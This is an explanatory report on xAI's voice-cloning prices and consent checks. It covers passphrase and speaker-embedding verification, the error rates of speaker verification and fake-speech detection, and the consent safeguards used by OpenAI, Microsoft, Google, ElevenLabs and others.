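The increase hardly matters for the audiobook. At 150 words a minute and six characters a word, including the space, the book would last about nine hours, so the speech still costs less than a dollar an hour. Retakes cost extra because xAI charges for all the text it receives, but an author could generate the whole book several times for less than the price of a printed copy.

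The price increase matters more to a call centre. *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0*, by the customer-service software company eesel AI, gives an example with a monthly bill of $16,000 for the voice model and $2,000 for the telephone service. At $0.08 a minute, the $16,000 covers 200,000 minutes of conversation, which is $6,000 a month more than at the old rate. If the agent uses xAI's own tools during a call, xAI charges for them separately, from $2.50 per 1,000 uses.

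At the same assumed pace, a minute of text read aloud costs roughly 1.4 cents. A minute of live conversation now costs about six times as much, but that price also covers listening to the caller and working out a reply. For messages that never change, such as opening hours, a business can generate the audio once, store it and replay it without paying xAI again.

### How the prices compare

Google and OpenAI also charge for text-to-speech by the character. These are their rates, from Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech pricing* and OpenAI's *TTS-1*, and the cost of the same audiobook at each rate.

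| Service | Per million characters | 500,000-character audiobook |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, ready-made or custom voice | $15 | $7.50 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 | $7.50 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 | $15 |
| Google Chirp 3 HD, ready-made voice | $30 | $15 |
| Google Instant Custom Voice, cloned | $60 | $30 |

xAI's advantage is clearest for cloned voices. Google charges twice as much for a clone as for a ready-made Chirp 3 voice, and four times as much as xAI does. The comparison with OpenAI is less certain. OpenAI lets customers use a voice made from a recording in its Text to Speech API, but it is unclear whether they can use one with TTS-1, its speed-optimised model, at the $15 rate.

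Reviews from the spring make xAI look cheaper than it is now because they use its old price of $4.20 instead of $15. At the old price, it was the cheapest service Techstackups' reviewer had tried, ahead of Smallest.ai at $8, Rime at about $30 and ElevenLabs at $50 to $100. At $15, xAI would rank behind Smallest.ai if the other prices have held. Build Fast with AI put ElevenLabs at $60 to $120, which is 14 to 28 times xAI's old price and four to eight times its new one.

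Live services are harder to compare because OpenAI and Google charge for units of audio data, while xAI charges by the minute. Artificial Analysis converts all three to a cost per hour of input audio. eesel AI quotes its figures as $4.80 for Grok Voice 2.0, $10.75 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 and $1.75 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. The OpenAI and Google figures come from a single test run and would change with how much the agent talks. SpaceXSI now advertises Grok Voice 3.0 as cheaper than other frontier models. In the earlier figures, Grok Voice 2.0 was cheaper than OpenAI's model but more expensive than Google's, and both rivals have since released newer live models.

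## How does xAI check that the voice belongs to the user?

Before xAI creates a custom voice in the console, it checks that the user has read a set passphrase aloud and that the same person recorded the reference clip. SpaceXSI promises in the launch announcement that every custom voice goes through both checks. Neither check uses a name, an identity document or an earlier recording of the speaker, so if they work, xAI knows that one person made both clips but not who that person is.

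### The passphrase check

xAI's speech-to-text software transcribes the phrase as the user reads it and compares the transcript with the expected words. The transcription service that xAI sells to developers can return a provisional transcript about every half second, according to xAI. By default, it leaves out "um" and "er", and developers can give it a list of words to expect, which makes it more likely to recognise them. If the passphrase check uses similar settings, a hesitant reader should have little trouble passing.

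The console gives the passphrase to whoever is making a voice, so it isn't secret like a password. It is meant to make the user say something that an old recording is unlikely to contain. Someone who has only a politician's podcast interview, for example, would need the politician to have said those words in that order.

xAI describes this step as confirming the speaker's "intent and presence", and elsewhere in the announcement it mentions consent. The check supports the claim of presence better than the claim of consent. The phrase in xAI's example is "My voice is my key", which mentions neither cloning nor xAI. A person could read it from a colleague's screen without knowing what it was for.

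Six months before the launch, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, proposed a stricter design in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). Its "voice consent gate" keeps a cloning model switched off until the speaker reads aloud about 20 words that state their consent and name the model. Anyone who reads such a sentence knows what they are agreeing to, and the recording is useful evidence if they later object. xAI could get the same benefit by changing the text of its phrase.

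### The speaker similarity check

With the passphrase check alone, a user could read the phrase in their own voice and then supply a minute of someone else's speech. The second check prevents this. Hugging Face's demonstration doesn't need a second check because it clones the voice from the consent recording itself. xAI clones from a separate, longer clip, so it has to check that the same person is speaking in both recordings.

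The software compares the speaker embeddings of the two clips. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the same score that researchers use to grade clones. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the formula is:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

The software calculates the top line by multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results. The bottom line is the two lists' lengths multiplied together, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths means that only the direction of each list affects the score.

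To show the arithmetic with lists of only two numbers, suppose the passphrase clip gives (0.6, 0.8), and two possible reference clips give (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Each list has length 1 as a vector, so the denominator is 1 in both comparisons.

| Reference clip | Calculation | Similarity | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 | Accept |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 | Refuse |

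The company chooses the threshold. At 0.97, the software would reject both clips, and at 0.5 it would accept both. A higher threshold stops more impostors but rejects more honest users, whose voices never match perfectly from one clip to the next.

A suitable threshold also depends on the embedding program. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, genuine speakers averaged 0.66, so a threshold of 0.7 would have refused many of them. Pairs of clips recorded in xAI's console should match more closely, because the user makes both within minutes, usually with the same microphone in the same room. But the passphrase clip gives the software little speech to measure, since a five-word phrase lasts only two seconds at 150 words a minute.

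xAI has not named its measure or its threshold. It may use cosine similarity, or it may have trained a separate program to score the pairs. On the product page for Grok Voice, xAI mentions only a "speaker embedding match".

### What a pass proves

Each check covers a weakness in the other. The table shows how they should respond to several kinds of attempt to clone a voice, if they work as xAI describes.

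| Attempt | Passphrase check | Speaker similarity check |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads the phrase and records the reference clip | Pass | Pass |
| A user reads the phrase, then supplies a clip of someone else | Pass | Fail |
| A user plays old recordings of someone else for both steps | Fail, unless a recording contains the phrase | Pass |
| An impressionist imitates a celebrity in both steps | Pass | Pass |
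| A user makes the phrase with another cloning tool and supplies a real clip of the victim | Pass, unless xAI detects artificial speech | Pass, if the fake is close enough |

A casual impostor would probably try the second and third approaches, and the two checks together should stop both. For example, someone who found a video of a former boss and wanted to clone the voice for a joke would fail in the console.

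The impressionist passes the check because the software compares the two clips only with each other. A bank that recognises customers by voice can compare a caller with a recording from an earlier call, but xAI has no earlier recording of a new speaker. It could compare new voices with a collection of famous ones, but it has not said that it does. The clone would copy the impression, which could still fool people who know the celebrity's voice only from television.

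For the same reason, the checks don't show that the speaker owns the account. xAI promises in its announcement to verify that "you're the voice owner", but "you" can only mean whoever is at the microphone. If a game studio brings in an actor to read the phrase and record the clip, the voice goes into the studio's account. The checks cannot show what the studio told the actor about how it would use the voice.

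The last attempt in the table is the hardest to stop. Hugging Face warned that its own consent gate was "not foolproof" because someone could generate the required sentence with another text-to-speech system. It suggested speaker embeddings as a possible improvement, and xAI uses them. They would detect a phrase spoken in a generic computer voice, but may miss one spoken in a good copy of the victim's voice. Zyphra found in its tests that a clone can match a clip more closely than another real recording of the same person does. xAI's software may measure voices differently, but any threshold low enough to accept honest users could also accept a good clone.

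### Can a customer clone an existing recording?

xAI states in the announcement that users can clone neither an existing recording nor another person's voice. Its own later pages conflict with the first half of that statement.

On its undated product page *Clone your voice*, xAI invites customers to "upload a short recording or record directly" in a web browser. It also says there that the passphrase and the recording must match, so xAI may let console users upload the reference clip as long as they also read the phrase. In that case, customers could clone their voices from old recordings, and the checks would still stop most attempts to clone anyone else.

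This would matter to people whose illness is changing their voice. Someone with a recording from before the diagnosis could upload it and read only the phrase now, without having to talk for a minute. But they might fail the check if their voice has changed too much since the recording.

The Enterprise route is harder to reconcile with xAI's statement. SpaceXSI lists the audio file as the only required part of the request, and none of the optional details is for a passphrase clip or proof of consent. SpaceXSI's current voice overview also shows a voice being created from a file and doesn't mention a passphrase.

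Other parts of the documentation also suggest that the two checks don't run on these requests:

- The speaker similarity check needs two clips, and the request carries one. xAI would have to get the passphrase clip some other way.
- The passphrase could in theory be part of the uploaded file, but xAI's advice on what to record includes no set phrase.
- The documented error messages cover a clip that is too long, a missing contract and a full voice collection, among other problems. None is for a voice that fails verification.
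- The sample program uses the new voice straight away, which leaves no visible pause for a person at xAI to review the recording.

xAI's documentation already included the upload route on 1 May, the day of the launch. So either xAI verifies uploaded voices in a way it has not described, or its promise that every custom voice passes two checks was wrong from the start.

xAI could be verifying these voices out of public view. A company has to contact xAI's staff before it can use the route, and they could ask how it gets permission from speakers, request sample consent forms or approve only certain uses. xAI could also screen the files automatically after they arrive. The documentation rules out none of this, and the lack of a published check does not prove that there is no check. For comparison, OpenAI requires customers who make a voice from a recording to provide a consent recording as well.

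The second half of xAI's statement is too broad, because customers can clone another person's voice if that person cooperates. It would be more accurate to say that cloning someone who has not taken part should be difficult in the console. For the Enterprise route, nothing xAI has published shows that the speaker has to take part.

### What the contract requires

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the published contract for business customers, makes customers responsible for getting consent. Under the version last updated on 27 October, customers are solely responsible for whatever they submit, and they promise that, to the best of their knowledge, they have all the consents they need. A separate privacy clause makes them responsible for obtaining consent to submit anyone's personal data, without the qualification about their knowledge. The contract has no clause on voice cloning or on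 how xAI verifies an uploaded voice.

Customers have a financial reason to keep these promises. If a singer sued xAI because a customer had uploaded the singer's voice without permission, the customer would have to defend xAI and cover its losses. The contract generally limits each side's liability to a year's fees, but that limit does not apply to this obligation. A large company would probably take this seriously, but a customer with little money, or one that expected to disappear before anyone sued, would have less to fear.

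xAI also reserves the right to monitor how customers use its services, and it can block particular inputs or outputs without notice. This allows xAI to look for misuse of cloned voices but does not oblige it to. Individual customers may have stricter conditions in their order forms, the separate documents that record each purchase. Outsiders would be unlikely to see these, because the contract's terms are confidential.

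SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) also prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person", violating someone's privacy or right to publicity, and getting around xAI's safeguards. Customers who break these rules can lose their accounts. An earlier version of the business contract, xAI's *Terms of Service*, explicitly barred customers from violating people's right to control the use of their "name, likeness, image, and voice". The current contract doesn't mention voices, but the policy's rule on publicity rights probably prohibits much of the same conduct.

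xAI can use these rules to act after misuse comes to light, but not to confirm in advance that the person in an uploaded file consented. Because xAI knows which company signed the contract, it may be able to trace a misused Enterprise voice more easily than one from an ordinary account. Most likely, xAI relies on this knowledge and the customer's promises, and the speaker has no direct part in the process.

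### Doubts at the launch

Early coverage mostly repeated xAI's account of the checks. The Decoder reported, without endorsing it, xAI's claim that the process makes it impossible to clone existing recordings or other people's voices. But the trade news site Social Media Today wrote that the process "isn't foolproof", expected some misuse and wanted to see how the checks worked in practice. It also asked what would happen to an employee's voice after they left the company, which neither check addresses.

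Social Media Today argued that the product added no major new safety risk, because AI tools were going to produce more deepfakes anyway, and that a check requiring a real speaker could be an improvement. That is a fair point about the console, but neither outlet mentioned the upload route, which was already in xAI's documentation. Their readers therefore had no reason to suspect that some voices might not go through the two checks.

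### What xAI has not disclosed

xAI has not explained whether the passphrase changes each time. Its published examples point in different directions. "My voice is my key" looks like a fixed sentence, while the *Clone your voice* page shows six unrelated words: lantern, river, copper, meadow, harbor and pine. These look like a random selection. If xAI drew six words from a list of 1,000, there would be 1,000^6, or 10^18, possible phrases, and an impostor could not expect to have a recording of the right one. With a fixed phrase, one recording of the victim saying it would work every time. Hugging Face recommends a new sentence for each session for this reason.

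A changing phrase is less useful against artificial speech, because a cloning tool can read out any words that appear on the screen. xAI has not said whether it screens either clip for synthetic speech or how it confirms that the sound comes from a live speaker. Hugging Face advises developers to accept the consent sentence only from a microphone, so that nobody can upload an edited recording. But a microphone also picks up a loudspeaker, and software can feed a file to a browser as if it were live sound, so without further tests "presence" means only that the right words arrived at the right time.

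xAI's current documentation also omits the check's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The false acceptance rate, which is the more important, is the share of impostor attempts that the check wrongly lets through. The false rejection rate is the share of honest attempts that it wrongly refuses. The software vendor Chatly pointed out at the launch that xAI had not published a false acceptance rate. Customers would need both rates, because a company can make either one look good by moving the threshold.

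Even a published false acceptance rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts xAI allows. If a check wrongly accepted 1% of impostors' attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts with the same voice are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a limit on retries would still help. xAI has not said whether it limits retries.

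Independent researchers could answer some of these questions by trying to get past the checks with the voices of consenting people. But under SpaceXSI's policy, they would also need xAI's written consent unless they belonged to one of its official red teams, the groups a company authorises to attack its own systems.

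## How reliable is a check of this kind?

Neither xAI nor anyone else appears to have published a test of the company's voice check. The best available evidence comes from tests of similar programs that compare speakers or detect artificial speech. This evidence is indirect, because xAI's software may be better or worse than the programs tested, and its users' recordings may be easier or harder to judge. It suggests that the check should stop most people who simply submit a recording of someone else's voice, but that a good artificial copy is much harder to stop.

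### Two kinds of error

A check can wrongly accept an impostor or wrongly reject an honest user. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, 10,000 impostor attempts would produce 100 unauthorised voices. At a false rejection rate of 3%, the check would reject 300 of 10,000 honest users.

This table uses invented numbers to show how both rates change with the similarity threshold.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | Unauthorised voices per 10,000 impostor attempts | False rejection rate | Refusals per 10,000 honest users |
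|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5% | 500 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 180 | 1.8% | 180 |
| 0.6 | 1% | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 0.7 | 0.1% | 10 | 12% | 1,200 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would prevent 170 unauthorised voices but cause 1,020 more refusals. Only better software or better recordings can lower both rates at once.

Researchers usually report the equal error rate (1.8% in the table), which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same. This measure makes systems easy to compare, but a company doesn't have to use that threshold. A cloning service has good reason to be stricter, because an honest user can try again after a refusal, while the victim of an unauthorised clone may not learn of it until someone has used it.

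Commercial pressure favors a more lenient check. If 10,000 people, 100 of them impostors, tried to create a voice and the company set the threshold at 0.6, the check would let one impostor through and refuse 297 honest users. The company would probably hear from many of those users, but it might never hear from the person whose voice was cloned.

### How well software tells speakers apart

The software now makes very few mistakes on the most familiar test, VoxCeleb1, which consists of celebrities' speech from online videos. One recent system has an equal error rate of 0.14% on the test's standard list of pairs. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites that result but shows that it is a poor guide to performance in harder conditions. The paper tests 18 publicly available models on 9.15 million pairs of clips, sorted into 11 kinds of difficulty, such as noise, distance from the microphone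 and a change of device. The best model, from the same family as the 0.14% system, had an average equal error rate of 9.96%, and the worst averaged 25.67%.

xAI's console avoids several of these difficulties by taking both recordings in one session, so the check should do better than these averages. But the passphrase is short, and people may read it in a different manner from the one they use in the longer recording.

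Half a second of speech is far too little for a reliable check. On VoxCeleb clips of that length, the 18 models had an average error of 31.2%, which fell to 4.7% at three seconds. On clips from CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, it fell from 36.1% to 15.6%. Software designed for short speech can do better. *Beyond Short Segments* (2026) reports that one such system cut the error on one-second clips by more than half, to 8.3%.

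Training matters as much as length. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, tested a public model on random four-second stretches of VoxCeleb1 and measured an error of 1.60%. Further training on a pool of 63,934 speakers reduced the error to 0.35%. xAI's passphrase may last only two or three seconds, but the software compares it with about a minute of speech, whereas Borodin and colleagues compared four-second stretches with each other. An equal error rate of a few percent, or less than 1% with very good software, would fit these results. Six unrelated words, as in the example on xAI's product page, should take longer to read than "My voice is my key" and give the software more speech to analyze.

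**Similar voices.** Tests that pair people at random can make the software look better than it is. *Clustering-based hard negative sampling for supervised contrastive speaker verification* (2025) explains that VoxCeleb1 also has a harder list, in which both speakers in every pair share a gender and nationality. The retrained model's error was 1.06% on this list and 0.52% on a broader one. The error also roughly doubled for every published system that Borodin and colleagues listed for comparison. The harder list is probably more relevant to a cloning service, since an impostor's voice may well resemble the victim's more than a random stranger's would.

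**Noise.** The same researchers made 26 degraded versions of their test clips by adding noise, echo, filtering and compression, including the kinds telephone networks use. Across all 26, the retrained model's error was 1.99%, more than five times its error on the originals. Before the extra training, the model's error on the degraded clips was 7.21%. Recording in a quiet room should therefore help an honest user pass the check as well as get a better clone.

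People are harder to recognise when their manner of speaking changes, for example when they speak with strong emotion. In *InterBias-SV*, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) measured an average error of 8.3% when both clips were neutral and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. These figures are too pessimistic for a commercial check because five of the 12 models were not specifically trained to tell speakers apart. The researchers also warn that they could not verify parts of their data. But Shangguan and colleagues found a similar weakness. Even the strongest models had errors of 26% to 27% in their hardest category, speech by the same people in different genres of Chinese media.

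This could affect customers who follow xAI's advice to record the longer clip in the style they want the clone to have. Someone who reads the passphrase flatly and then performs the longer clip may get a lower similarity score than someone who speaks the same way throughout.

**Languages.** The TidyVoice 2026 Challenge tested whether software could recognise people who switch languages. Of the 42 teams, the best had an equal error rate of 1.39% and the worst 21.44%, while the organisers' own system scored 9.06%. One entry shows how far a company's internal tests could understate the error. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) reports an error of 2.18% during development and 8.40% in the final test, which used 2,200 new speakers and 38 languages absent from the training data.

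In that final test, the error rose by only about 0.3 percentage points when the honest speaker changed language. It rose by about 1.9 points when the impostor and the target spoke the same language, presumably because the software could no longer use the difference in language to tell them apart. Hosseini-Kivanani had designed the system to ignore language, so other software may have more trouble with a user who reads an English phrase and then talks in Spanish.

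In the OpenSVBench tests of English accents and Chinese dialects, even the strongest models had errors of 20% to 22%. One model trained on the Chinese collection had an error of 12.0% on its dialects but 28.9% on the English accents. The recordings also differ in other ways, so accent may not explain the whole gap. With a single threshold, the check could still refuse some groups of honest users far more often than others. An overall refusal rate would hide this, so xAI would need to measure refusals separately for each group.

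### Why a copied voice is a different problem

A speaker comparison tests only whether two clips contain the same voice. If someone replays a genuine recording of the victim, the correct result is a match, and the same is true, for practical purposes, of a very good artificial copy. Making the comparison more accurate doesn't help, because the result is already correct.

Stopping these attempts requires a separate program that looks for signs of how the sound was produced. A replayed recording has passed through a loudspeaker and often through a second room, and both can leave traces. Artificial speech may contain small flaws from the software that generated it. A program that has learned to recognise one kind of trace won't necessarily recognise the other. ASVspoof, a series of research contests in detecting fake speech, has therefore treated them as separate tasks. The plan for an earlier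 edition, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), had one task for recordings replayed in a physical space and others for speech produced by text-to-speech software or by voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) measured how artificial speech affects an ordinary speaker comparison. Like the one xAI describes, the program it tested compares speaker embeddings, in this case by cosine similarity. Its equal error rate was 5% when the impostors were other real people, and much higher when they were artificial copies of the right person's voice.

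The researchers also calculated a combined penalty for all the errors, on a scale where a system that accepts every clip scores 1. The speaker comparison alone scored 0.69. The best entry in the contest, which combined a speaker comparison with detectors of artificial speech, scored 0.08. That is strong evidence for adding such a detector to a check like xAI's, if xAI doesn't already have one.

### How well software detects artificial speech

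ASVspoof 5 attracted 53 teams. The organisers started with English audiobooks that almost 2,000 people had recorded on their own equipment, and outside research groups made artificial copies of the voices. The final test of stand-alone detectors contained 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 artificial ones. The artificial clips came from 16 methods that were absent from the training data, and seven of these altered the audio to mislead detectors, speaker comparisons or both. The organisers also compressed some clips, as is done for phone calls and music files.

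Under the strict rules, teams could use only the contest's training data, while looser rules let them start from large models already trained on other speech. The best equal error rate was 8.61% under the strict rules and 2.59% under the looser ones. The organisers' two reference detectors, whose designs had done well in earlier contests, had equal error rates of 29% and 36%.

But good results in the contest did not carry over to other recordings. In the full evaluation, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) tested four of the five best detectors from the looser category on samples from older collections. Each sample had 3,000 genuine and 3,000 artificial clips.

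| Source of the clips | Lowest error among the four detectors | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone task | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake task | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from social networks and video sites | 6.9% | 14.7% |

Most of the older artificial speech was probably cruder, so its quality is unlikely to explain the higher errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the peculiarities of particular collections. They trained another detector on seven different selections of contest data and tested it on 14 collections. More varied training data helped somewhat, but even with the best selection, the error averaged 11% and ranged from under 2% to 26% across collections.

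Research on newer speech generators supports the same conclusion. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on speech from recent systems, including ones that work like language models. Their performance dropped substantially, and each had its own blind spots. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a November report, calls unfamiliar generators a fundamental problem for the field. Having xAI's staff listen to the clips would not solve this problem, since players in Müller and Choong's online game recognised only 71% of the fakes.

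A company in xAI's position would therefore have to keep retraining its detector as new generators appeared. It can produce as many examples as it likes from its own voices, but it would also need a steady supply from other companies' tools and freely available models.

Detectors also reject some genuine speech. According to the November report, some false alarms are unavoidable, and Wang and colleagues expect the distinction between real and artificial speech to become less clear. Some compression software rebuilds a person's speech with a neural network and leaves traces like those of a speech generator, and AI noise removal might do the same. A detector could flag an honest user whose headset or laptop cleans up the sound automatically.

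#### Choosing the threshold in advance

Equal error rates flatter detectors because researchers find the threshold afterwards, when they know which clips were fake. A company has to choose it beforehand. The contest organisers therefore also scored every detector at a fixed threshold, which they calculated from two assumptions: that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as refusing a genuine clip, and that one clip in 20 is fake. The relative weight of a wrongful refusal is then:

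(1 × 0.95) / (10 × 0.05) = 1.9

The threshold is the negative natural logarithm of this number, or about −0.64. The most accurate detector in the contest, with the 2.59% error, would have accepted every clip, real or fake, because its scores ran from 0 to 1, all above the threshold. A simple conversion of the scores corrected most of the problem. The third-place detector had an error of 3.42%, but its scores were sensibly scaled, so it would have worked far better than the most accurate one if neither had been adjusted. For this reason, the two error rates at the threshold xAI actually uses would be more informative than an equal error rate.

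#### The gap in the evidence on replay

ASVspoof 5, the newest contest, had no replay task, so its results don't show how well software can recognise a loudspeaker in front of a microphone. This is a considerable gap for a check that relies on the speaker being present. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the 2017 contest was entirely about replayed speech and that the 2019 contest covered both replay and artificial speech.

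### What several layers can add

An imperfect check can still prevent a lot of abuse. Live capture and a new phrase each time make it hard to pass with old recordings. A detector may catch artificial copies that would pass the speaker comparison, and account records help the company deal with the ones it misses. Each layer requires more skill, time or luck from an impostor, and many casual ones would probably give up.

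Hugging Face suggests supplementing its own consent gate by checking where the audio came from and using technical data from the live recording.

Another invented example shows why layers work best when they address different problems. Suppose that a speaker comparison accepts 97% of honest users, 1% of people who try to pass with their own voice, and 90% of good artificial copies. The company then adds a detector that accepts 96% of genuine speech and 10% of artificial speech. If the two programs make their mistakes independently, the shares that pass both are:

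| Attempt | Speaker comparison | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 97% | 96% | 93.1% |
| Impostor using their own voice | 1% | 96% | 1.0% |
| Artificial copy | 90% | 10% | 9.0% |

The detector cuts the share of copies that succeed from 90% to 9%, but it makes almost no difference to ordinary impostors, whom the speaker comparison already stops. It also raises refusals of honest users from 3% to 6.9%. If the detector let through 25% of the copies from a new, unfamiliar generator, 22.5% would pass both programs, which is much worse than 9% but still much better than 90%.

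In practice, the two programs' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A noisy microphone could make the same honest user fail both, so total refusals might be lower than in the table. Allowing a limited number of retries would let some of those users pass, especially if the software prompted them to move somewhere quieter.

Account records are useful mainly after a voice has been created. Hugging Face's design lets a company save the recording of the speaker's consent. If xAI keeps its passphrase recordings, it could compare the one used for a clone with the voice of the person complaining about it, and look for accounts that have failed the check with many different voices. It could then remove every voice an offender had made, not just the one in the complaint.

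These layers can protect people only where xAI applies them. For a file uploaded through the Enterprise route, xAI would have to rely on detection software, its records and whatever it privately asks of the customer.

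## How do other companies check for consent?

OpenAI and Microsoft also let business customers upload recordings to clone, but they require a second recording in which the speaker reads a statement about the cloning. Google uses a similar statement. Speechify, a text-to-speech company, has the speaker read a new phrase for every clone. ElevenLabs accepts a ticked checkbox for its quick clones and checks the speaker's voice for its more faithful ones. xAI's console falls between these approaches, but the documentation for its Enterprise route describes no role for the speaker.

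In this table, the last column shows whether a customer can submit an existing audio file as the sample of the voice.

| Service | Who may clone | What the speaker says | Does software compare the voices? | Does a person review the request? | Existing recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI console | Any customer in the permitted area | A passphrase | Yes | None described | Unclear |
| xAI Enterprise | Enterprise customers | Nothing documented | None documented | Unclear | Yes |
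| OpenAI | Approved customers | A fixed consent statement | Yes | Approves the customer | Yes |
| Microsoft | Approved organisations | A statement with the speaker's and company's names | Yes | Approves the customer | Yes |
| Google | Approved customers | A fixed consent statement | Unclear | Approves the customer | Unclear |
| Speechify API | API customers | A new phrase each time | Yes | None described | Yes |
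| ElevenLabs instant | Account holders | Nothing | Probably not | None described | Yes |
| ElevenLabs professional | Paying customers, own voice only | Verification lines | Yes | On request | Yes |

### A recorded statement of consent

OpenAI offers cloning from recordings only to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales team. Each voice requires two audio files. In one, the speaker reads a fixed statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice" and gives OpenAI consent to make a synthetic version. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the software to copy. OpenAI publishes the statement in 16 languages and rejects any recording that departs from the wording. It also rejects the request if the two files contain different speakers.

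The English statement has 21 words and takes a little over eight seconds to read at 150 words a minute. It is about four times as long as "My voice is my key", so the comparison should be more reliable. The speaker also knows what they are agreeing to.

But OpenAI takes both the consent recording and the voice sample as uploads and doesn't require a live microphone. A match between them shows that the speaker read the statement at some point, perhaps months earlier. The same consent recording can also be used for several versions of a voice, so the actor doesn't have to repeat it whenever a sample turns out badly.

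OpenAI also lets any API customer create a new voice by describing qualities such as its accent, pitch and pace. This requires no consent recording because the software doesn't copy anyone's voice, and OpenAI prohibits requests to imitate a named person. The voices work only with GPT-Live, OpenAI's live conversation model, and the company warns that another customer could end up with a similar one.

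Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* gives the same English consent statement as OpenAI's, but with Google's name. According to a software directory's entry for *Chirp 3*, Google restricts cloning to approved customers for safety reasons. A directory is a weak source for a company's rules, but the restriction would be similar to those at OpenAI and Microsoft.

Microsoft asks for a more specific statement. The speaker gives their full name, names the company that will use their voice, and says they are "aware" that the company will create and use a synthetic version of it. The customer also enters both names, which must match the recording. Another company could not easily reuse the recording, because the speaker names the original company in it. The wording is weaker in that a person can be aware of a plan without agreeing to it, but the speaker could hardly claim later that they weren't told about the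 cloning.

Customers can record the statement in Microsoft's web portal or upload it. Microsoft uses it to verify that the same person speaks in the other recordings. *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* sets the same requirement for Microsoft's higher-end service. A Microsoft privacy notice describes a method much like xAI's. Software may transcribe the statement, check it against the script, and compare the speaker's voice with randomly chosen parts of the training audio. Choosing the parts at random makes it harder to hide a second speaker in a long set of recordings.

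Microsoft also vets the organisations that apply to use its cloning tool. *Microsoft Restricts Custom Voice and Facial Recognition AI Access* reported that the company narrowed access to the tool when it revised its Responsible AI Standard. Applicants fill in a registration form, and Microsoft turns down anyone who uses a personal email address. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI describes a person listening to each new voice.

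### ElevenLabs' two standards

According to ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning*, users create an instant clone by uploading or recording audio, naming the voice and confirming that they have "the right and consent" to clone it. The speaker does not have to be present. ElevenLabs also blocks clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices, but this does little to protect a private person whose voice is on a video website.

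ElevenLabs has much stricter rules for professional clones. Customers may clone only their own voice, even if another person consents. A game studio, for example, would have to ask its actor to create and verify the voice in the actor's own account, then share it through a private link. *Professional Voice Cloning* accepts existing recordings, but the user also has to read verification lines aloud. ElevenLabs compares these lines with the longer recordings, according to Limebear's guide to the two products, *Instant vs. Professional Voice Cloning*.

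Honest users can fail this check. ElevenLabs advises them to use the same equipment and speaking style as in their samples, and warns that reading a line more than once may cause a failure. Users who run out of attempts can wait 24 hours or ask support to look into it. The advice about style fits the research on speaker comparison, in which errors rose when people changed how they spoke.

ElevenLabs gives conflicting accounts of how it checks consent for instant clones. Its *Voice cloning* describes a "voice-captcha" that confirms the speaker's participation for both instant and professional clones. But the instructions for instant clones include no such step, Limebear mentions only a confirmation of consent, and the company's safety page mentions technological verification only for professional clones. Instant clones therefore probably require only that the user tick a box to confirm consent.

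In the same explanation, ElevenLabs acknowledges that its verification cannot guarantee that a recording belongs to the person making the request, "only that the requester was present and actively participating". This limit applies to any check that has no trusted earlier recording of the speaker, including xAI's.

### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025, the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It reported that four of the six had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

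The organisation's head of technology policy explained the method to a US Senate subcommittee that May. Brookman (2025) writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that the researchers chose free or cheap services with a range of safeguards. On each one, they tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked only for a ticked box or a similar declaration.

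Descript and Resemble AI did more, but accounts of Resemble AI's check differ. Brookman says both companies required a specific phrase. NBC Miami reported that Resemble AI required users to record in real time, which the researchers easily got around by playing a recording from a computer. In NBC's account, only Descript had a somewhat effective safeguard, because it required a specific statement of consent. If that is right, requiring users to record in real time is a poor check unless they must also say a specific phrase.

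The test used only one employee's voice. That was enough to identify the four services with no technical check, because any other voice would have given the same result. It is much weaker evidence of how often a determined impostor would get past Descript.

The test also showed that a company can check the speaker's consent while knowing little about the customer. Descript, which had the best consent check, let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both. Consumer Reports recommended that companies have the speaker read a unique script, and that they also collect the customer's credit card details so they can trace a fraudulent clone to its maker.

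### What has changed since the test

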